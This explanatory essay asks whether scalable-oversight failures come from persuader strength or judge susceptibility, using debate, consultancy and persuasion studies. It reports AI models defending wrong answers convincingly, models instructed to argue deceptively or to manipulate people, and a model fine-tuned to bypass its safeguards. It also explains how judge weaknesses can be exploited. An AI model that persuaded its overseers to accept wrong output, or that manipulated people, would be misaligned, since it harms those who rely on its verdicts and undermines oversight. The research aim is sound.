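# Persuader strength and judge susceptibility as causes of oversight failure

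## What an oversight failure is and why one pairing cannot explain it

In AI oversight, a judge checks an AI system's output and decides whether to accept it. The judge may be a person or another AI model. The persuader, usually an AI system, produces the output or argument that needs the judge's acceptance. An oversight failure is a wrong verdict by the judge after seeing the persuader's output, and the most concerning kind is accepting something wrong. A failure can happen because the persuader argued well or because the judge was easily moved, and these causes call for different remedies.

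*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) documents one such failure in detail. Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 worked on a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and must then produce a new grid exactly. Its grid was wrong in 165 cells, but it defended the grid with a tidy explanation: the output had four quadrants, with the input copied into two and mirrored in the other two. The judge, the older Opus 4.5, checked the rows that Opus 4.6 had vouched for, found that they matched, and accepted the answer. It never tested the explanation on the puzzle's third example, where the bottom-right quadrant is not a copy of the input.

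The grid is a divergent output because it looks acceptable but is wrong. The term does not imply deceit. Elasky and colleagues let Opus 4.6 defend whatever answer it had come up with, so it may simply have been mistaken. Deceit may also add little to a model's influence on a judge. In tests of models that judge answers about images, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that ordinary plausible explanations shifted judgments about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion did.

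The ARC transcript supports two readings. Opus 4.6 may have been a strong persuader, since it supplied a coherent frame and drew the checking towards cells where the frame held. Or Opus 4.5 may have been a careless judge, since it had the example that refuted the frame available throughout. Both descriptions are accurate, so this pairing alone cannot show which one explains the failure.

Opus 4.5 wrongly accepted an answer on 27.7 percent of the 119 puzzles in this condition. Opus 4.6 gets about four puzzles in ten wrong, so Opus 4.5 accepted roughly seven in ten of those wrong answers. When Opus 4.5 saw the answers without a defence, it accepted roughly four in ten of the wrong ones, so the defence made it considerably worse at rejecting them. These results do not show whether the defence would have misled another judge as much, or whether another model's defence would have misled Opus 4.5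 as much. Testing the same pair on more puzzles would make the figures more precise but would not answer either question.

### Scalable oversight

Much of the research on such failures belongs to scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. On that definition the judge is the weaker party more or less by construction. The practical worry comes from training. Developers use human feedback to shape their models, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, argue that this feedback will have to stay accurate even as AI systems reach and pass expert level. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.)

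Superhuman systems are hard to obtain for experiments, so researchers create and study a smaller gap between persuader and judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the persuaders, but not the judges, read a science-fiction story. Kenton and colleagues added tasks, in mathematics and logic among other fields, where both sides see the same material but the judge is a less able model. The ARC pair also differs in ability. Working alone, Opus 4.6 solved 60.5 percent of the puzzles and Opus 4.5 solved 28.8 percent.

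When verdicts serve as training rewards, accepting a wrong answer matters more than rejecting a right one. Elasky and colleagues point out that rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a rejected right answer only goes unrewarded.

### How persuader and judge meet

In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge, who can usually ask it questions, decides. Researchers often assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. In the open version, which produced the ARC case, the adviser defends the answer it prefers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

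In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems present opposing answers to the judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Elasky and colleagues used a variant in which one model proposes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. On the ARC puzzle, the critic objected to the repeated copies of the input but then stopped pressing the objection. Opus 4.5 still checked the objection against all five examples, and it rejected the grid it had accepted in consultancy.

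In direct persuasion, the judge starts with an opinion and the AI system has instructions to argue for a particular answer, whatever the judge thinks. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. The model argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it, whether or not it was correct.

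### What researchers count

Judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is the usual measure in consultancy and debate, but it requires questions with known answers. Khan and colleagues also use the win rate, which doesn't require known answers because it measures how often the judge picks a given persuader's answer, right or wrong. The two measures can differ. If a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer has 50 percent accuracy, while the consultant has a 100 percent win rate.

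Studies of direct persuasion measure verdict flips, where the judge switches to the persuader's answer, and belief change, which is how far the judge's confidence moves. Some flips would happen anyway, so Jones and colleagues compare them with a chance rate. A person with confidence *c* in their first answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, would switch by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2, which is zero for someone who is certain and one half for someone with no idea. In their first experiment, this chance rate averaged 40 percent on the final question, which the researchers had chosen because participants were unsure of it. GPT-4.5 persuaded 79 percent of participants to switch to its answer. Confidence moved towards that answer by 33 points, on a scale from −100 to +100.

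Accuracy on that same question fell only slightly, from 51 percent before the conversation to 47 percent after, even though most participants changed their minds. GPT-4.5 always argued against the participant's first answer there, so it talked some people out of the right answer and nearly as many into it. The relevant figure for oversight failure is the model's success rate when it argued for a false answer, which was 82 percent.

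Failure can also be measured in money. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026), one language model asks for donations from another, which has a fictional $100 and instructions to keep as much of it as possible. This setup only loosely resembles oversight, because a donation isn't an error in the way that a wrong grid is. But the first model still gets the second to depart from its instructions, and the share donated measures how far.

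### Two persuaders and two judges

If the holder gives away $60, the requester may have been persuasive, or the holder may have been easy to persuade. "One game cannot say," Sadab and colleagues write. Some definitions build in this ambiguity. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) scores a persuader by how often a listening model adopts a false fact from it, and scores the listener's resistance as one minus that rate. A pair with a success rate of 70 percent therefore gets 0.7 for persuasion and 0.3 for resistance, both from the same measurement.

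An experimenter needs at least two persuaders and two judges to separate the persuader's effect from the judge's. The table gives the failure rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, in three invented cases.

| Case | Persuader | Careful judge | Careless judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weak | 10% | 60% |
| A | Strong | 20% | 70% |
| B | Weak | 10% | 20% |
| B | Strong | 60% | 70% |
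| C | Weak | 10% | 20% |
| C | Strong | 20% | 70% |

In every case, the careless judge accepts 70 percent of the strong persuader's wrong answers, which is about the rate for the ARC pair. An experimenter who has tested only that pair cannot tell which case applies.

One test keeps the strong persuader and replaces the careless judge with the careful one. If the careful judge accepts 60 percent, this is case B, and the persuader would seem to be the problem. If it accepts 20 percent, the judge clearly matters, but the case could be either A or C. Against the careless judge, the weak persuader does nearly as well as the strong one in A and far worse in C. Testing both persuaders on the careless judge alone therefore identifies A but cannot distinguish B from C. The two tests together distinguish all three cases, but only because the weak persuader gets the same 10 percent past the careful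 judge in each. A real experimenter cannot assume that fourth result. If it were 20 percent in case A, the strong persuader would have an advantage against the careless judge and none against the careful one.

Several well-known experiments vary mainly the persuader or mainly the judge, not both. Kenton and colleagues' main results come from one persuader, Gemini Pro 1.5, in front of four judges. Khan and colleagues rated twenty persuaders in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo, though they also tried other judges on a set of debates. In a particularly clean test of the judge's effect, Elasky and colleagues left every word of their consultancy transcripts on coding problems unchanged and replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with the larger Qwen3.5-122B. The judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, rose from 0.692 to 0.805. This shows that the judge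 matters with that persuader, but not how much the persuader matters.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) recorded a win rate for every pairing of overseer and overseen model in their games. They write that earlier work on debate had not explicitly compared judges, which seems slightly unfair to Kenton and colleagues.

### Main effects and matchup effects

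A full table allows two kinds of statement. The first is about main effects. A main effect is the average change in outcome when one party is replaced by another, taken over all its opponents. In case A, the careful judge accepts 15 percent on average (the mean of 10 and 20) and the careless judge 65 percent, so the judge's main effect is 50 points. The persuader's main effect is 10 points, because average acceptance rises from 35 percent with the weaker persuader to 45 percent with the stronger one. In case B, the judge's main effect is 10 points and the persuader's is 50. In case C, both are 30 points.

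Case C also has something left over. Its four cells average 30 percent. The strong persuader stands 15 points above that average and so does the careless judge, which together predicts 60 percent for the two of them. The actual figure is 70. Those 10 extra points are the matchup effect, what remains of a pair's result once both main effects are removed. Put in plain words, the strong persuader's advantage over the weak one is worth 10 points against a careful judge and 50 against a careless one. In A and B the advantage is the same whoever is judging, and the matchup effect is zero. (With many persuaders, many judges and noisy results, the same idea becomes a division of variance.)

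Sadab and colleagues report a real table of this shape. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on transcripts of requesters that had extracted money, and another on transcripts of holders that had given nothing. Then they played trained and untrained versions of each role against each other. Each cell shows the share of the $100 that the holder gave the requester.

| | Trained holder | Untrained holder |
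|---|---|---|
| Untrained requester | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| Trained requester | 2.1% | 99.0% |

The holder's main effect is about 94 points and the requester's about 5, which looks like a more extreme version of case A. However, the untrained holder already gave away 90.6 percent, so a better requester could gain at most 9.4 points. Sadab and colleagues say the table cannot be used to rank the two kinds of training for this reason. Against a different set of holders, the same training raised the requester's take by 24 points, from 43.6 to 68.0 percent.

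Persuader strength and judge susceptibility must therefore be defined against a stated set of opponents. Persuader strength is how much a persuader raises the failure rate across a given set of judges. Judge susceptibility is how much a judge's failure rate rises under persuasion across a given set of persuaders. Both measure only the increase in failures, because a judge can also be wrong without persuasion, as Opus 4.5 was on many answers.

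### Why the answer matters

A team trying to lower the 70 percent failure rate can change the judge, the persuader or the protocol between them. In case A, replacing the careless judge with the careful one cuts the rate to 20 percent, while restraining the persuader cuts it only to 60. In case B, the two effects are reversed. In case C, either measure alone cuts the rate to 20 percent and both together cut it to 10, so it makes sense to start with the cheaper one. A team that has seen only the original pairing has no grounds for choosing between the measures, and in case A or B it could easily spend its whole budget on the one that lowers the rate by only 10 points.

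Anyone who deploys a model to guard a budget faces the same choice. Sadab and colleagues reason that if the outcome depends on the persuader, defence means testing the model against reworded requests and filtering what reaches it. If the outcome depends on the model holding the budget, it makes more sense to focus on choosing and training that model.

Changing the protocol can help even when the persuader and judge stay the same. Adding the critic led Opus 4.5 to reject the ARC grid it had accepted, with the same answer in front of it. But a better protocol and a better judge correct some of the same errors. When Elasky and colleagues used the larger judge on the coding problems, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 0.140 to 0.033 in macro-F1, because the larger judge already caught more of the errors without a critic.

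## Persuader strength

A persuader can raise a judge's failure rate in several ways. It may be more prone than other systems to submit wrong or harmful output. It may be better at producing harmful output that works, such as a program with a hidden flaw that still passes its tests. Or it may be better at making its output convincing. A persuader can have one of these qualities without the others. A model that writes very plausible explanations but is seldom wrong will cause few oversight failures, and so will a model that is constantly wrong but convinces no one.

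Willingness and the ability to produce something that works determine how often the judge faces a divergent output. (When a system is honestly mistaken, willingness plays no part and its error rate takes the place of both.) How convincing the output is affects what the judge does next. The failure rate is therefore a product of two factors:

failure rate = P(divergent output) × P(accepted, given divergent output)

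For the ARC puzzles, the two factors are about 40 and 70 percent, and their product is the failure rate of roughly 28 percent.

### Splitting the difference between two systems

Suppose systems A and B do the same kind of task and the same judge evaluates their outputs. A produces divergent outputs in 20 percent of tasks and the judge accepts 50 percent of them, so A's failure rate is 10 percent. B produces divergent outputs in 40 percent of tasks and the judge accepts 60 percent of them, so B's failure rate is 24 percent.

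B's failure rate is 14 points higher than A's. B produces divergent outputs 20 points more often, and multiplying by the average acceptance rate, 55 percent, attributes 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11, or 11 points, to production. The judge also accepts B's divergent outputs 10 points more often, and multiplying by the average production rate, 30 percent, attributes 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, or 3 points, to acceptance. Using averages is a convention. Changing one factor at a time from A's figures gives 10 points from production, 2 from acceptance and 2 that appear only when both change, which averaging splits equally. Either way, B fails more often mainly because it produces more divergent outputs, so making its arguments only as persuasive as A's would leave most of the difference.

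A and B faced the same judge, so the 3 points can't come from a difference between judges. They seem to reflect more convincing outputs from B. But the acceptance rates of 50 and 60 percent each depend on both the persuader and the judge, so a stricter judge would change both rates.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent outputs | 20% | 40% |
| First judge accepts | 50% | 60% |
| Failures with first judge | 10% | 24% |
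| Stricter judge accepts | 10% | 30% |
| Failures with stricter judge | 2% | 12% |

With the stricter judge, the gap between the systems is 10 points, with 4 from production (0.20 × 0.20) and 6 from acceptance (0.20 × 0.30). The same two systems now seem to differ mostly in how well they convince the judge. The production part fell from 11 points to 4 because an extra divergent output adds to the failure rate only if the judge accepts it. The production rates of 20 and 40 percent are the only figures in the table that describe the persuaders alone.

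### How often a model tries and how often it succeeds

Researchers can measure a model's willingness to persuade without a real judge. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked models to persuade a simulated user of 600 claims, from "cake is better than pie" to encouragement of serious crimes. A separate model then checked whether each reply contained an attempt at persuasion, regardless of whether the simulated user was convinced. They chose this design partly because it would be unethical to try to talk real people into terrorism for an experiment. Attempts are also worth counting by themselves because even a low success rate on such topics could do serious harm.

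Willingness was easy to change. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused between 10 and 40 percent of the plainly harmful requests, depending on the topic, but almost never refused after the researchers fine-tuned it to bypass its safeguards. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found attempt rates below 10 percent for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, whereas its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had attempted persuasion in only 35 percent of cases. Removing two sentences from the instructions, one of which called the exchange a research study, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 75 percent. Its rate was also lower when it reasoned more before answering, at about 90 percent on the low setting and 25 percent on the high one. So even willingness, which describes only the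 persuader, depends on the persuader's instructions and settings. A model that persuades when asked may also never mislead its overseer unprompted.

Google DeepMind measured both attempts at manipulation and effects on participants in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided money between two investment funds or chose between two food supplements. Some then talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option, while others read cards that favoured one option. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the other, they gave it the same sort of goal without telling it to use such tactics, and told it not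 to deceive.

The model used manipulative tactics much more often when instructed to. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of its replies contained at least one such tactic with the instructions, and 8.8 percent without them. The instructions had much less effect on people's views and choices. On policy, both versions moved people more than the cards did on most measures, with no significant difference between the versions. On finance, the instructed version strengthened more people's existing views but did not change more people's minds or persuade more of them to invest. Health was the clearest exception, because the instructed version changed more people's minds there.

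Some tactics may have backfired. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, while those in which the model disparaged other people or raised doubts about the participant's surroundings tended to produce more. These are only correlations, and a model might well appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting.

These figures should not be multiplied as in the formula, because the attempt rate counts replies, and only in the policy studies, whereas the success measures compare whole groups of participants with the groups that read cards. Participants may also have changed their minds because of an ordinary argument rather than manipulation. Still, the results are good evidence that the number of attempts is a poor measure of success. Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon", since an attempt succeeds only if a particular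 person changes their view. Their data support this, since outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons with the same model as persuader.

It is less clear whether Gemini 3 Pro persuades better than its predecessor. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model was not significantly better at manipulating people than earlier models. In their follow-up, Kowal and colleagues object that the odds of belief change roughly doubled on average between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, and that the study had too few participants to confirm a difference that large. They think Gemini 3 Pro is probably more willing and more effective. They are right that a non-significant result with wide error bars doesn't show that the two models are equal, but those error bars also make the doubling weak evidence that Gemini 3 Pro is more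 persuasive.

### The selection problem

Acceptance rates for wrong answers are hard to compare even with a single judge, because each system makes its own mistakes. Suppose systems A and B each attempt 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. The judge accepts 30 percent of wrong answers to easy questions and 70 percent of wrong answers to hard ones, whichever system gives them. Neither system is more convincing than the other, but if a larger share of A's mistakes are on hard questions, A will have the higher acceptance rate.

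A gets 20 easy and 20 hard questions wrong. The judge accepts 6 of the easy errors and 14 of the hard ones, or 20 of 40 (50 percent). B gets 20 easy and 60 hard questions wrong, and the judge accepts 6 and 42 of those, or 48 of 80 (60 percent). These acceptance rates are the same as before, and so are the overall failure rates of 10 and 24 percent. But the 3 points that seemed to reflect B's more convincing outputs now come entirely from which questions B gets wrong.

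With real models, this problem probably makes more capable models look more persuasive than they are. As a model improves, it tends to stop making mistakes on easy questions first, so its remaining mistakes are on questions where the judge also struggles. The ARC acceptance rate of seven in ten comes from a design with this weakness, because Opus 4.6 defended its own answers and the rate covers only the puzzles it got wrong.

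The usual remedy is to toss a coin to decide whether each persuader argues for the right or the wrong answer, so that all persuaders defend wrong answers on the same mix of questions, apart from chance differences. In the comments on Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), a post that argues for letting the AI choose its side, a researcher who had used the coin toss in experiments gives a related reason. If a model is right 90 percent of the time and chooses its own answers, a judge can reach 90 percent accuracy by always agreeing, without supervising the model. Starting from even odds makes it easier to see what a protocol contributes.

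Tests with assigned answers, however, measure only how well a persuader defends a wrong answer that someone else picked. The persuader might never have given that answer, and it may defend its own mistakes better or worse. An experimenter could instead compare two systems only on questions that both get wrong, but those questions are few and unusually hard, and the systems may still give different wrong answers. It also helps to subtract the judge's failure rate on the same outputs without any argument, as in the comparison of defended and undefended ARC answers.

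### Measuring against a fixed judge

Once the questions are comparable, the simplest way to compare persuaders is to test them all on the same judge and record their win rates, as developers do in safety tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results from MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI devised. One model tries to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns, without saying the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini that does not reason before answering, and the older Grok 4 won 13 percent against the same opponent.

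Because the opponent was the same, the difference must come from the attackers or from chance. The system card does not report how many games were played, so chance is hard to rule out. The result also does not show how either model would do against a different opponent, or at a task more like defending a wrong answer. xAI describes the game as a particularly simple test of manipulation.

When persuaders argue against each other, as in debate, researchers can convert their wins into Elo ratings. The gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated persuader wins. If A's rating is *d* points above B's, A should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, which is 64 percent for a gap of 100 points and 91 percent for a gap of 400. Khan and colleagues rated their twenty persuaders this way. In an online comment, Akbir Khan, the study's first author, says one debater is more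 persuasive than another if it wins whichever answer it has to defend. This test avoids crediting a debater for having the easier side. But because the judge decides who wins, the ratings measure how persuasive the debaters are to that particular judge.

Researchers can also make one model more persuasive in steps. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N arguments and a scoring model picks the one it rates most convincing to the judge. Raising N strengthens the persuader without retraining it. Khan considers this a very good approximation of training a model by reinforcement learning, which would reward it for winning.

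Roger used the best-of-N results of Khan and colleagues to ask whether correct answers keep their advantage as persuaders improve. In their consultancy experiments, arguments for the correct answer convinced GPT-4-Turbo much more often than arguments for the wrong one. The gap in win rates narrowed as N grew, but Roger expects it to widen when measured in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. For example, if the win rate rose from 60 to 90 percent for wrong answers and from 80 to 97 percent for right ones (invented figures), the gap would shrink from 20 points to 7 but grow from 0.98 to 1.28 in log odds. Roger prefers log odds because he thinks they are the natural scale for rewarding a model for being convincing. Whichever scale is used, though, a judge who has to accept or reject each answer does very badly if it accepts 90 percent of the wrong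 ones.

The most direct method is to train the persuader on the judge's reactions. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a plan to do this for debate, using reinforcement learning to reward each debater according to the judge's confidence in its answer. Training shows how persuasive a model can be when it is optimized to win, which prompting alone may not show. But a persuader trained against one judge may learn that judge's weaknesses, so a high win rate could overstate its strength against other judges.

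### Language models and human persuaders

Many studies have compared language models with human persuaders, and the results vary widely. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined twelve comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found no clear difference between the models and people. The pooled Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples, was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093.

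Results varied widely around the average, and about 76 percent of that variation came from differences between the studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the conversation design (a single message or a dialogue) or the domain (such as politics or health) explained these differences. None had a significant effect alone, but together they explained about 82 percent of the variance between studies. This suggests that an AI system's persuasiveness depends heavily on how and where people use it.

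The 82 percent figure deserves little confidence. The authors warn of overfitting, and the problem is serious. The twelve comparisons they list cover only seven distinct combinations of model family, design and domain, while the combined statistical model has six coefficients, so it could fit almost any set of results. Every Claude comparison used dialogue and every GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 comparison used single messages, so the effect of the model is hard to separate from the effect of the format. In the analysis, the GPT-3 family also comes out as more persuasive than the GPT-4 family once the other factors are held constant, which is difficult to believe. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the variation comes from the judge, because nearly all the participants came from similar online panels, mostly in the United States.

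The pooled figure also depends on which studies are included. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) built an automated meta-analysis system and tested it on nearly the same question. The system included eight studies, five of which were also in the earlier analysis, and produced a pooled figure of 0.143, with an interval from 0.059 to 0.226. They regard the two figures as broadly similar, but this understates the difference, since the earlier analysis found no significant difference and theirs found a significant advantage for AI. One of the three additional studies also should not have been included, because it measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them.

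An average across models from 2021 to 2025 is a poor guide to newer models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations in four experiments, with models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first three, participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader. The AI systems moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did and 5.6 points further than the top performers in a persuasion tournament. They also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

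Political opinions have no answer key, however, so a shift in opinion isn't an oversight failure. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven studies in the 2025 meta-analysis, is the most useful experiment on oversight failure. People took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. The experiment randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question, which avoids the selection problem.

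| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Followed truthful persuasion | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Followed deceptive persuasion | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy after truthful persuasion | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy after deceptive persuasion | 55.1% | 62.4% |

People working alone were right 70.2 percent of the time. Claude's deceptive arguments lowered accuracy by 15.1 points and the human ones by 7.8, so Claude's strength, defined as the increase in failures, was about twice as great. Its compliance rate for deceptive arguments was 45.7 percent, less than a third higher than the human rate. Claude's lead in compliance was 10 points for deceptive arguments and 3 for truthful ones, but comparing those leads is less fair than comparing accuracy with that of people working alone. Most people would have followed truthful advice anyway because they already had the right answer, so there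 was little room for a lead.

The same comparison shows that truth was easier to argue for. About 30 percent of solo answers were wrong, and Claude's truthful arguments corrected a net 41 percent or so of these (12.2 percentage points). Its deceptive arguments made wrong around 22 percent of the answers that had been right (15.1 of 70.2 points). Human persuaders corrected 26 percent of the wrong answers and made wrong 11 percent of the right ones. The judges evidently had some ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

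Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It began at about 13 points in overall compliance and fell by about a point with each question. The decline was significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After participants had stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5 percent of the time instead of 72.6 percent. Compliance with human persuaders showed no such drop. A persuader's strength can therefore change even against a single judge, because the judge learns from catching it arguing for a wrong answer.

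A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, gave a weaker result. Overall, participants followed it about as often as they followed human persuaders, though it was better at deception, at 34.7 percent compared with 28.2 percent. Liu and colleagues took the human figures from the first experiment, for the question types both experiments shared, so participants were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human persuader.

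What makes the models convincing remains uncertain. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and that persuaders who used more of these words got more compliance. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation on their own conversations, it failed because their AI systems used fewer such words than people did. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion much better than these words did. It also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, which suggests that a persuader could gain from adding claims whether or not they are true.

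### Does convincingness belong to the persuader?

All these measurements treat convincingness as something a persuader or an argument has. In the comments on *Open consultancy*, Khan disputes this assumption.

Roger's proposal concerns an AI system that knows more than its judge and may want to mislead. He would train it to be as convincing as possible and then let it choose which answer to defend. He gives each question two scores. *c*c measures how convincing the best case for the correct answer is, and *c*i measures the same for the incorrect answer. If *c*c is higher than *c*i, the system earns the most reward by arguing for the truth, whatever it would prefer.

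Roger then uses the scores to argue that a single adviser that chooses its side can work better than debate. In one toy model, the case for the truth is slightly more convincing on average, but the effect of any particular argument on the judge varies a lot and nobody can predict it. When two debaters present their cases, which one is more convincing is mostly luck, and the judge picks the right answer only about half the time. The single adviser can't predict how its arguments will affect the judge either, so it does best by always choosing the side that is more convincing on average, which is the true one.

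Khan's objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Roger's comparison treats *c*c and *c*i as fixed, so that they keep their values when the protocol or the judge changes.
2. The same argument is more or less convincing in different protocols. In a debate, the judge weighs two cases against each other, so their chances of winning have to add up to 1. In consultancy, the judge hears only one case, and a judge who hears the other case on another occasion might find it just as convincing.
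3. Judges in scalable oversight are not experts. Khan says he could produce plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of them would accept it. So there is no guarantee that *c*c is higher than *c*i for a given judge.
4. Convincingness therefore has to be stated relative to a judge and a protocol, and scores from consultancy can't settle how well debate would work.

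The second premise is hard to deny. Opus 4.5 accepted the ARC grid in consultancy and rejected it in debate. Roger had already called it somewhat unrealistic to assume that placing two arguments side by side leaves both equally convincing. In his reply, he agrees that interactions between arguments often matter, but considers it an empirical question when they do and for which tasks.

Whether the third premise holds depends more on the task. The truth was much easier to defend for the story questions used by Khan and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues found the same for their quiz. That may well not be true of a proof about square roots if the judge can't follow it. There is also little evidence about persuaders trained specifically to convince. Roger later noted that Kenton and colleagues did not test whether arguing for the true side is the best strategy for such a persuader, and that finding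 out would probably require fine-tuning models.

Khan's conclusion still leaves persuader strength usable as a measure if persuaders keep their ranking when the judge changes. A chess rating also depends on the opponents a player has met, but it is useful because players who beat one set of opponents usually beat others too. An experimenter can test whether persuader rankings hold across judges by giving several persuaders the same questions and assigned answers, pairing each persuader with the same set of judges under one protocol, and ranking the persuaders separately for each judge. If the rankings agree, the strongest persuader is the greatest concern whoever is judging. If the persuader that ranks first with one judge ranks last with another, an average across judges would be misleading.

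A stable ranking of persuaders is a weaker requirement than a stable effect, because the order can stay the same across judges while the size of the gap changes. In case C of the earlier table, the strong persuader did better with both judges, but its lead was much larger with the careless one. A developer could use the ranking to decide which persuader to restrain first, but not to estimate how many failures that would prevent.

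The best evidence that rankings hold comes from Hackenburg and colleagues. They divided their participants in 14 ways, by characteristics such as demographics and politics, which produced 49 groups. AI had a significant advantage over human persuaders in 45 of them, and the advantage ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. The highest of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 4 points below the AI average. However, the groups overlap and consist entirely of people who volunteered for online surveys, so they are much more alike than 49 separate judges might be. The study also compares AI with people, so it doesn't show whether one AI system keeps its lead over another, which a developer choosing between models would need to know.

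AI's lead over people held across most audiences but disappeared under a different protocol. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the elite debaters about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. They then limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying, as the debaters had. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead disappeared entirely. Khan's point about protocols therefore holds even where the ranking stays the same with a different judge, and a figure for persuader strength means little without the message length and reply speed under which it was measured.

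## Judge susceptibility

To measure a judge's susceptibility to one persuader, an experimenter shows the judge the same wrong outputs with and without the persuader's argument and subtracts:

susceptibility = P(accepts a wrong output, with argument) − P(accepts it, without argument)

Averaging this over a stated set of persuaders gives a susceptibility figure for the judge. On the ARC puzzles, Opus 4.5's susceptibility to Opus 4.6 was about 30 points (70 − 40).

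A judge can accept many wrong outputs without being susceptible. An incompetent judge can't tell right outputs from wrong ones, whether or not anyone argues for them. A judge with a strong response bias may be somewhat able to tell them apart but accepts most outputs anyway. A stubborn judge doesn't change its verdict in response to any argument, even a good one for a right output that it was going to reject. The table gives an invented example of each, with a persuader that defends every output, right or wrong.

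| Judge | Wrong outputs accepted, without → with argument | Right outputs accepted, without → with argument |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 10% → 50% | 50% → 90% |
| Incompetent | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |
| Biased towards accepting | 50% → 50% | 90% → 90% |
| Stubborn | 10% → 10% | 50% → 50% |

When shown arguments, the first three judges accept half the wrong outputs, but only the susceptible judge does so because of the arguments. Making the persuader less convincing would help only that judge. The stubborn judge has the lowest failure rate and zero susceptibility, but it rejects half the right outputs and no argument can correct it.

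*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tests judges in debates where one model neutrally explains the correct answer to a question, another argues forcefully for a false one, and a third picks between them. Its main measure, the persuasion override rate, is the share of questions on which the false answer wins. Without a no-persuasion baseline, this rate can't separate judges who were persuaded from those who already believed the false answer. The questions come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so a judge may well have believed the false answer before reading either argument. Agarwal and Khanna also used the same model family for all three roles in each debate, so a difference between two families could come from the judge, the persuader or the model that explains the truth.

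### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well a judge tells right outputs from wrong ones and how ready it is to accept any output. If *H* is the share of right outputs that the judge accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones, then

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*))/2

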